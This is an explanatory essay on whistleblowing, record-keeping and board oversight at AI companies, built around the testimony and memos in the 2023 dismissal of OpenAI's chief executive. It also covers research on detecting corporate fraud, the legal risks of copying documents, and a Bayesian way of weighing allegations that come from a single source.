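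AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, makes a similar criticism. AIWI points out that the policy has no explicit separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, which it says California law requires, and no commitment to report regularly to directors on how staff use the system. It still considers the policy the most comprehensive published by a leading AI company, and accepts that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down.

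Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI reported that Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under policies it had not published. Staff can report anonymously through a system supplied by the hotline company NAVEX. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, but staff who distrust that person have been able to go to the board instead. Under an earlier version of the policy, the director who handled these reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee with a complaint about him might not find that reassuring, even though it would formally bypass him. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements,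 but neither is an obvious place to allege that the chief executive has misled the board.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and in January 2026 AIWI still counted it among the companies that had not published one. Its staff come under Google's Code of Conduct, which sets out reporting channels, forbids retaliation and also covers contractors. Because Google owns DeepMind, a report through Google's channels can reach people senior to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but this does not mean it can bypass Google's own leaders.

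### Who uncovers wrongdoing in ordinary companies

The best evidence on how concealed misconduct comes out concerns financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 lawsuits by American shareholders from 1996 to 2004. They excluded companies with less than $750 million in assets and cases that looked weak, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then searched about 800 news articles for each case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

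The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. This fits the idea that a board learns more once the person who controlled the information has left. The table shows who uncovered the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
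| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The federal securities regulator | 7% |

Employees (first row) uncovered more frauds than any other group, but only about one in six. Auditors did worse than one might expect, probably because they risked losing the client by exposing fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it. Auditors' share of the discoveries rose from 6 to 24 percent after a stricter auditing standard in 2002, which suggests that clear duties can partly make up for bad incentives.

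Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study makes boards look less effective than they are because it omits frauds that directors stopped before the cases reached the courts or the newspapers.

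People who report concerns outside their company have often reported them internally first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the federal securities regulator had done so, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI warns that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure shows that using the official channel doesn't guarantee safety, but not that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, since most people start inside.

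Stubben and Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16 percent concerned business integrity, including bribery and conflicts of interest, and under 1 percent concerned accounting. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits, although one might expect many reports to indicate more problems.

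The differences were modest. A 2018 version of the study compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies vary. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that greater use went with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1 percent less paid in settlements. Over three years the figures were 6.9 percent and almost 20 percent, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*. The hotlines may not have caused any of this, since managers who encourage complaints may also run their companies better in other ways. The data came from a company that sells hotlines, and the researchers could not read the text of the reports. Welch has also argued, in Security Magazine, that second-hand reports are more credible than companies used to think, which matters to directors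 because they hear most things second-hand.

These results apply only partly to AI companies. Short sellers and analysts together uncovered more than a quarter of the frauds in the table, but they follow companies whose shares trade publicly, and OpenAI's did not in 2023. With fewer outsiders watching, insiders probably matter more at such a company than the 17 percent suggests. But a fraud usually breaks a law and leaves false figures that someone can check, whereas experts can honestly disagree about whether a model needed more testing. The fraud research is more relevant to Toner's complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information, because directors can compare what he told them with the company's records.

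The research on hotlines fits this problem less well. Stubben and Welch studied reports that employees made to management, and their results suggest that hotlines help managers find problems lower down in the company. A complaint about the chief executive has to go first to someone who answers to the directors, not to management.

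## Writing concerns down: memos, screenshots and private notes

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had heard complaints about Altman from two of the company's most senior people, Sutskever and Murati. They asked Sutskever for written evidence. A written record lets directors compare what different people have told them and gives investigators something to check after memories have faded. Sutskever's memos are less useful for this than their length suggests, mainly because much of their content came from one other person.

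### How Sutskever compiled his memos

Sutskever said in his deposition that he first discussed Altman with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo, which he said was meant to paint a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples, largely backed by screenshots from Murati's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Sutskever thought he had probably shown Murati the finished memo, but he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the directors.

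At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He could still have compiled the memo at the directors' request, but because he already favoured dismissing Altman, it is best read as a one-sided case whose writer had tried to be careful.

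Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) quotes the trial judge as writing that the board reviewed it before dismissing Altman. Press reports put the whole compilation at about 70 pages, so the Brockman memo might account for the pages beyond 52, but this is a guess.

Sutskever sent both memos as disappearing emails because he worried that they would leak. He sent the one on Altman only to the three outside directors. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

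### What the memo on Altman contained

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The table lists the parts of the memo that lawyers read out or described at the deposition, with the source Sutskever gave for each. In the table, DSB stands for the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

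| Part of the memo | What Sutskever alleged | Where he got it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's earlier job | Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive |
| "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought about the safety board and GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots |
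| "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and took no firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired | Murati, for the example about Daniela Amodei |
| The episode with Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how he would run the company | Partly Sutskever's own experience |
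| "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman retaliated after Murati criticised him | Murati, including a screenshot of her written review of Altman |

Murati was a source for every row except the fourth, about Pachocki, where Altman had spoken to Sutskever directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, the company lost months of work as a result, and this was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman.

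The memo also contained screenshots of texts between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had come from Murati too. He "fully believed" what she told him and did not check it with the others involved. But he suggested people the directors might want to interview, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Naming these people was one of the memo's better features, because it gave the directors a way to test his account without relying on him or Murati.

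OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever at the deposition and repeatedly asked who had told him each thing. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman's character more broadly. He objected to the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people were willing to believe, and predicted that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman. In 2024 he wrote that its leaders had told Altman they should find someone else to run Y Combinator if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, and that Altman had agreed.

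### Dario Amodei's notes

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, kept private notes about OpenAI's leadership over several years while he worked there. The public knows about them mainly from an investigation of Sam Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz described the memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

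Press reports differ on how much Amodei wrote. Tech Brew refers to over 200 pages of his notes, while Farrow himself describes more than 200 pages of documents that include the notes. The full set is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which pages are Amodei's, when he wrote each entry or how often he described something he had seen himself. They can check Sutskever's memo against his answers under oath, but for Amodei's notes they depend on what journalists chose to quote.

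Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* treats Amodei's notes as separate from Sutskever's material but broadly in line with it. The article takes the overlap as a sign that concern about OpenAI's leadership came from more than one source, not as evidence of wrongdoing. That seems right, and it matters because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. But Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so his notes cannot confirm anything that happened in 2023, only that someone had similar complaints earlier.

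Amodei's position also affects how far the notes can be relied on. He now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, though he did not when he wrote the notes, and at OpenAI he was a party to some of the disputes. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions struck him overall as unfair. According to the memo, they included control of all research and Brockman's dismissal. Someone in a power struggle can still keep accurate notes, but a reader would want to see the entries favorable to Altman as well as the unfavorable ones.

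### What makes a record useful later

A good record gives both the date of the event and the date the writer wrote it down. Investigators usually give more weight to a contemporaneous record, such as a note or message written at the time, because the writer did not yet know how things would turn out. In a memo compiled later, only the material written at the time is contemporaneous. Sutskever's memo included such messages, but also a story about why Altman had left Y Combinator in 2019.

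The writer should also say how they know each thing. The Y Combinator story had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, and any of them could have misunderstood it. A memo can include second-hand evidence like this, which is often how a serious problem first comes to light, but should label it as second-hand. Sutskever said he realised only "in hindsight" that he did not know whether Altman had wanted GPT-4 Turbo reviewed, though he thought he knew when he wrote the memo.

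Murati was closer to that episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, in video testimony played at the trial, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. TechYes reports that she then asked Kwon, found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and made sure the model went through the board. Murati therefore knew first-hand what each man told her, but not what Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had been unclear, or Altman had misunderstood him, she could have heard two different accounts without anyone lying.

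In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed lawyers to ask Toner about an article she had co-written, but excluded testimony quoting a Wall Street Journal report because no witness at the trial had written it.

Exact words matter most when the complaint is about honesty. Murati testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). To check that, an investigator needs the exact wording and date of each statement. A paraphrase can make two vague promises look contradictory, and a chief executive may have changed his mind between two conversations. "Lying" is a conclusion about what someone knew and intended, so it is better to write down what he said and let the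 reader decide.

A screenshot of an important message should include the messages before and after it, the date and the names of the people in the conversation, because even exact words can be unclear without context. During the five days after his dismissal, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). A reader who sees only those two messages cannot tell what "this" was.

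People find it harder to remember to write down what they did not see and what might excuse the other person. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions, but a chief executive might put off answering two valuable colleagues in the hope of keeping both. Sutskever may have been right that this did harm, but a memo that mentioned the kinder explanation would have been more convincing to a director who liked Altman, and an investigator could have used it to work out what to ask him.

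### Keeping a record secret without losing it

Sutskever had good reasons for secrecy. The screenshots could have exposed Murati as a source while she was still working for Altman, and an early leak would have given Altman time to rally support. But disappearing email was a poor way to protect the memos, because directors who are about to dismiss a chief executive may need to reread the evidence, show it to a lawyer and explain it to their successors.

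The memos did not stay secret. At the deposition in October 2025, Musk's lawyers learned that Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo. They asked for it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Sutskever objected that it was confidential and outside the agreed scope, and offered to let them review it under strict conditions, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. A magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered him to produce it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that Hixson accepted that Musk's side had had no basis to know the memo still existed, because the public knew only that it was "self-deleting". MLex names Brockman as the author, but Sutskever wrote it. The trial judge upheld the order at the end of October.

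A court may one day read what people write about a chief executive. In July 2025, Judge Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Brockman's private journal came out in Musk's lawsuit, and a judge in a separate copyright case later ordered OpenAI to produce it too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

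Deleting records can also be illegal. In American federal courts, a party has to keep relevant documents once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable. In 2023, Google was defending an antitrust suit by the games company Epic. It had let employees' chats delete themselves after a day, and the judge told jurors that they could infer the lost messages would have hurt Google. A board planning to dismiss a famous chief executive can usually foresee a lawsuit, so it should turn off automatic deletion before it starts collecting evidence.

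Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer only if they were made to get legal advice, and it protects the communication rather than the facts in it. A memo written for another purpose does not become privileged when a lawyer receives a copy. Musk's lawyer, Molo, made this point at the deposition when Sutskever's lawyer stopped Sutskever from saying which lawyers had the Brockman memo.

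A company's legal department represents the company, so attorney-client privilege normally belongs to the company, which can waive it. An employee who confides in that department about the chief executive cannot count on the conversation staying secret. Employees in this position and outside directors need their own lawyers, because the company's lawyers usually work with the chief executive every day.

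Copying documents carries its own risks. Employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, and someone who downloads thousands of files may be fired or sued for stealing trade secrets, even if a few of the files show wrongdoing. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. It may not protect an employee who reports the release of a risky model, because the release may not break any law.

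Courts tolerate some kinds of copying more than others. In 2010, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the case of a personnel executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages for her discrimination lawsuit. It told judges to weigh, among other things, how an employee got the documents, who she showed them to and how sensitive they were. An employee is therefore usually safer copying little and showing it to few people. Often she need only write down where a message is and let someone with authority retrieve it. Secret recordings are riskier, since California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

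Directors have more freedom than employees because Delaware law lets them inspect a corporation's records for purposes reasonably related to their position. An employee who passes relevant messages to a director therefore has a much better defence than one who passes them to a friend or a newspaper. The boundary may still be unclear. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to its oversight bodies that they had acted within the working norms of the time. If those norms had changed, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They also denied being the source of a press leak. Their letter is one side's account. But if staff do not know what they may share, some will write nothing down, and outsiders cannot easily make up for the missing records. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's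 safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that the companies themselves currently control how much outsiders find out when something goes wrong with safety.

The directors' own outside lawyers could have kept the original of a memo like Sutskever's, logged who opened it, and kept the names of sources on a separate sheet. That would have kept the memo off systems run by the chief executive's staff without deleting anything.

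### Rewriting a complaint about a skipped safety review

Suppose that an engineer at an invented AI company hears something alarming from the manager in charge of releases, and sends this to a director:

> The CEO lied to get the new model out without a safety review. Legal never signed off and everyone on the release team knows it. He always does this.

All of it may be true, but the director cannot tell where to begin. The engineer could write this instead:

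| Line | Entry | How she knows | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I am writing this on Tuesday 12 March at 18:40. The release is planned for Thursday. | First-hand | File history; release calendar |
| 2 | At about 14:10 today, the release manager told me that the chief executive had said to her on Monday: "Legal says this one doesn't need the safety board." I wrote the words down during our call. | Second-hand: she heard him, I did not | Interview both of them |
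| 3 | She said she had then asked the general counsel, who told her he had not given that advice. | Second-hand | Interview the general counsel; read any messages |
| 4 | At 17:55 I opened the release tracker. The entry for the safety review was blank. | First-hand | The tracker's edit history |
| 5 | I have not seen any messages between the chief executive and the general counsel. I do not know whether a review took place without anyone recording it. | What I did not see | The safety board's minutes |
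| 6 | Reviewers filled in the tracker late for two earlier models. Our policy also exempts minor updates, and the chief executive may think this is one. | First-hand, except for his opinion, which is my guess | Earlier entries; the policy |
| 7 | Added Wednesday at 09:05: I have given this note to the chair of the audit committee. I left the original messages where they were. | First-hand | Ask the chair |

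The original complaint combined three questions that could have different answers: whether the model needed a review, whether it got one, and whether the chief executive misreported the legal advice. In the OpenAI episode, according to Murati, Altman misreported the lawyer's view, but the model went through the safety board anyway. An investigator who asked only whether the model had been reviewed would have missed the alleged misreporting.

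The revised version leaves out the word "lied" because, even if the general counsel confirms line 3, the director will know only that the chief executive's statement was wrong, not whether he knew that when he made it. It also leaves out "He always does this." If the engineer knows of other occasions, each needs its own dated entry. If she doesn't, the director learns from the phrase only that she is angry.

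This much caution could make an urgent problem look minor, so the release date is in line 1. The director has less than two days and should start with line 5, because the safety board can quickly say whether it has reviewed the model. The interviews about who said what can wait until after Thursday.

The new version does expose the release manager, who may not have expected the engineer to repeat what she said. The engineer should ask her first, unless the danger is too pressing to wait, and should encourage her to write a note of her own. Her note would be better evidence than line 2, because she heard the chief executive say it.

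## Testing the allegations and choosing a response

Sutskever had told the outside directors his memo's main charge in conversation before he sent it. They still had to decide how much of it was true and how to respond. At his deposition nearly two years later, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked Sutskever what he had done to check the memo. Her questions are a good guide to what a board should ask before acting on such a document.

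### What Sutskever had checked

By his own account, Sutskever had checked very little. The memo traced the Y Combinator story to Lightcap and described what Kwon thought about a safety review, but Sutskever had not spoken to either of them. It mentioned that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. She was an obvious person to ask whether Altman had retaliated against Murati, but Sutskever had not asked her. He had also repeated a claim from Murati about how Brockman left an earlier job, without asking Brockman. When Eddy asked why he had not talked to these people, he answered that it had not occurred to him.

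He trusted Murati, and nothing in the deposition suggests that she made anything up. But an honest person can misread a conversation or remember only the hurtful parts. Checking with Yoon or Kwon would have protected Murati too, because Altman's defenders could not have dismissed the memo as one executive's grievances.

Sutskever drew much the same lesson, testifying that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He did not withdraw the memo. When asked about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view of it.

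Sutskever did not know whether the directors had interviewed McGrew and Ryder, as he had suggested, and as far as he knew nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. The outside directors may have made inquiries he never heard about. According to Transformer, Toner has described several weeks of intensive discussion, during which two executives talked to the directors and sent them screenshots. The two were evidently Murati and Sutskever, so the directors could question their existing sources in person but did not gain a new one from these talks.

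### The GPT-4 Turbo allegation, person by person

The dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is the best documented item in the memo. The allegation changed as it passed through at least five people.

1. **Kwon and Altman.** Kwon was OpenAI's general counsel. Only he and Altman know first-hand what he told Altman about the review, if he told him anything.
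2. **Murati.** When she checked Altman's claim of legal clearance with Kwon on Slack, Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she described a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts and, to be safe, made sure the model went through the DSB.
3. **Sutskever.** He took Murati's screenshots and put them under a heading that accused Altman of lying to her.
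4. **The outside directors.** They read Sutskever's version. In one press account of McCauley's deposition, she connected the false report of legal advice with a launch in India. Other accounts describe the Indian launch as a separate episode, in which Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT without finishing a safety review. An employee told McCauley about that in December 2022, almost a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.
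5. **The lawyers at the trial.** Molo asked his expert witness, Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

By the last step, the charge had changed from misreporting a lawyer's opinion to skipping a review, and Murati's testimony contradicts the second charge. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The journalist or McCauley may have merged the two episodes, and lawyers base hypothetical questions on the version that helps their client.

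The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Altman gave Murati an account of legal advice that the lawyer, Kwon, did not recognise when she asked him. Kwon's word "impression" fits an honest misunderstanding about as well as a lie. A representative of OpenAI, where Kwon is still an executive, has said that the matter was "not a big deal". That is fair about the model, since on Murati's account it went through the DSB. It is less convincing about Altman's reliability, because Murati made sure the review happened only after she had checked what he told her.

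A board that wanted to investigate this could take two obvious steps, neither of which required judging Altman's character. It could ask Kwon what he had told Altman, and when. It could also check the DSB's records to see whether the DSB had reviewed the model, on what date and at whose request.

### The directors' grounds, and why they stopped there

The directors have never based their decision on GPT-4 Turbo or any other single episode. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the jury in video testimony that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a fuller list of her concerns, including Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to the board's oversight, his "manipulation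 of board processes" and complaints from two of his senior managers about how he managed. A few weeks after the dismissal, she had told the Wall Street Journal that its purpose was to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023).

She argues for judging the pattern as a whole because Altman could always offer an innocuous-sounding explanation for any one case. After years of such explanations, she said, all four directors who voted to remove him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Judging the pattern is reasonable when someone's individual statements are hard to prove false, but it is also hard to defend oneself against. A chief executive can answer a charge about a particular meeting, but if directors have come to expect deception, they may count each good answer as further evidence of it. One safeguard is to look for evidence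 of candor, such as occasions when Altman brought the board bad news unprompted. None of the directors' public accounts mentions such a search.

The directors also had evidence that did not come from Sutskever or Murati. According to later press accounts, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, which let users adapt the model to particular tasks or use it as a personal assistant. After this meeting, McCauley heard about the launch in India, which Altman had not mentioned in hours of briefing. Toner also says that in late October 2023, after she published her article, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. The directors could test that allegation by comparing what he had told each of them.

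Toner has given slightly different accounts of ChatGPT's launch. On the podcast in 2024, she said the board learned of it on Twitter. In her deposition, she said she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both can be true, since different directors may have learned of it in different ways, and both support her main point that the board wasn't told beforehand. Zilis, then a director, supported that point in her testimony, saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

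According to Toner, the directors did not interview more people before voting because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board and prevent a vote once he had "any inkling" of what they were considering. They therefore told almost no one in advance except their lawyers. Sutskever, who had kept the memo from Altman, had the same fear. The directors also saw little use in a gentler approach. Toner said they had already been trying to set up better structures and processes, and the two executives had told them that Altman could not or would not change.

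The fear had some basis. If Toner is right about October, Altman was already trying to change who sat on the board, and the four directors needed all of their votes. Each extra interview also made it more likely that Altman would find out. If each person questioned had a 10 percent chance of letting him find out, two interviews would carry a 19 percent chance of a leak, and five would carry a 41 percent chance. That risk is a good reason to avoid a broad inquiry, but a weak reason to avoid two or three careful conversations. Requesting the DSB's records would have been even safer, because Toner had asked for safety paperwork before.

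Sutskever himself later called the process "rushed", and put this down to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

### Altman's answer

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Molo asked whether he agreed with Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the old board had dismissed him for lying.

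His explanation was that there had been "misunderstandings". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." According to California Insider, he also said that he felt bad about the misunderstandings and had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also spoke of "a breakdown of trust" and denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" or misleading anyone in the company.

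He complained that the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* quotes him as calling the episode "such a failure in governance" that he almost did not return. His complaint about justification has some merit, because a person accused of a pattern of behavior needs examples to answer the accusation, and the directors did not give him the memo before they voted.

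In interviews before the trial, Altman had offered a more specific explanation, saying he used to be "too much of a conflict avoider". This would explain a good deal, since someone who dislikes confrontation may let two colleagues each believe they have won, which is close to what Sutskever said happened to him and Pachocki. It explains less about GPT-4 Turbo, where Murati accused him of misreporting a fact, and about the GPT-4 features, where the question was whether a panel had approved them.

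Murati's testimony helps both sides. She said Altman was at times deceptive, and she agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. But she called her criticism "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) adds that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed directors for a fuller justification. So the person who supplied most of the evidence did not think it called for dismissal. Toner has said the executives later tried to minimise what they had told the board. Murati may well have been sincere in her October complaints and still been appalled by the directors' response in November.

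### What the witnesses had at stake

Nobody who has given evidence about the dismissal is disinterested. Some of the interests pull in opposite directions.

| Person | Interests that could affect their account |
|---|---|
| Sutskever | Put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion in May 2026; thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees; founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024; had clashed with Altman over who would direct research |
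| Murati | Became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman; now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab; says Altman undermined her |
| Toner | Says Altman tried to push her off the board; lost her seat when he returned; OpenAI's lawyer raised her past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president |
| McCauley | Lost her seat when Altman returned |
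| Zilis | Works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children |
| Kwon | Still works for OpenAI under Altman |
| Altman | His job and reputation; investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, which he says he disclosed, recusing himself where appropriate |

A witness is more believable when their evidence goes against their own interest. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he wrote the memo, even though his fortune depends on OpenAI. Murati, who now competes with OpenAI, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Neither Thinking Machines Lab nor Safe Superintelligence existed in 2023, so a wish to damage a competitor cannot explain the messages from that year. Ambition or resentment still could, since Murati was a natural successor to Altman and Sutskever had lost ground to Pachocki.

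Molo lists four sworn witnesses, but some of them relied on others for their information. Sutskever learned most of what he wrote from Murati, and Toner and McCauley learned much of what they knew about the executives from Murati and Sutskever. Murati is the main first-hand witness to how Altman treated his managers, and Sutskever adds the Pachocki episode. Toner and McCauley speak from their own experience about how Altman treated the board, and Zilis supports them about ChatGPT.

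### How much ten allegations are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a one in five chance that a chief executive habitually misleads people, or odds of 1 to 4. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, the director multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely the new evidence would be if the pattern were real to how likely it would be if the pattern were not real.

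| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the pattern is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Ten independent items | 1,024 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Ten items from one source | at most 5 | at most 5 to 4 | at most 56% |
| Ten items from one source and two independent interviews | at most 80 | at most 20 to 1 | at most 95% |

In the second row, each item is twice as likely to turn up if the pattern is real than if it isn't, so each one doubles the odds. Ten items multiply the odds by 1,024, which turns 1 to 4 into 256 to 1, high enough that even a sceptical director would act.

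In the third row, all ten items come through one colleague. Perhaps she is angry with the chief executive, or remembers only the conflicts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that she would have produced the same ten items even if there were no pattern. If the pattern is real, that chance can't be more than 100 percent. The ratio of the two chances is therefore at most five, and the odds rise to no more than 5 to 4. An eleventh item from her changes little unless it makes an innocent explanation of the whole collection less likely.

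Screenshots make it less likely that she misremembered, so the 20 percent might drop to 5 percent, which would raise the odds to as much as 5 to 1. But screenshots don't show what she left out.

The last row adds interviews with two people who saw different events. Each gives an account that is four times as likely if the pattern is real as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds by sixteen, so 5 to 4 becomes 20 to 1. That is a bigger shift than ten further screenshots from the same colleague could produce. If one person confirms the pattern and the other contradicts it just as strongly, the odds return to 5 to 4. An interview with someone who heard the story from the original source adds almost no evidence.

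OpenAI's directors were between the second and third rows. Most of their memo came from Murati, but they also had Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 features and their own comparison of what Altman had said about her seat. If those two additional pieces of evidence each deserve a factor of four, the directors had reached 20 to 1 without interviewing anyone. Someone who accepts Altman's account would set both factors close to one, because a busy chief executive can misremember what a panel approved, and directors discussing a colleague's future can easily misunderstand each other. Much of the disagreement about whether the directors knew enough depends on these two episodes, which have received far less attention than the memo.

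### Why losing confidence takes less proof than establishing a lie

To show that someone lied, one has to show that a statement was false, that the speaker knew it was false and that the speaker meant the listener to believe it. The last two concern the speaker's state of mind and usually have to be inferred. The standard of proof depends on the setting. In an American civil court, a claim normally has to be more likely true than not, though many states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

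A board that dismisses a chief executive does not have to meet any of these standards, and OpenAI's bylaws allowed dismissal without cause. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts generally won't second-guess directors who decide in good faith, without a conflict of interest and after informing themselves adequately. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the last condition in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), when it held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they had seen no written terms. That case concerned a merger, but a director who votes to dismiss an executive based on a memo should also be able to say what she did to test it.

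A court has to establish what happened, while directors have to decide whether they can rely on the chief executive next month, when a new model is ready and he tells them that the safety tests went well. Someone could accept everything Altman said on the stand and still conclude that directors can't rely on him. If a chief executive's statements keep leaving directors with a false picture, they can't supervise the company, even if he never meant to mislead them. His intent does affect the remedy, though. Clearer procedures can prevent misunderstandings but won't do much about deliberate deception, and directors who never asked for written reports share the blame for their confusion.

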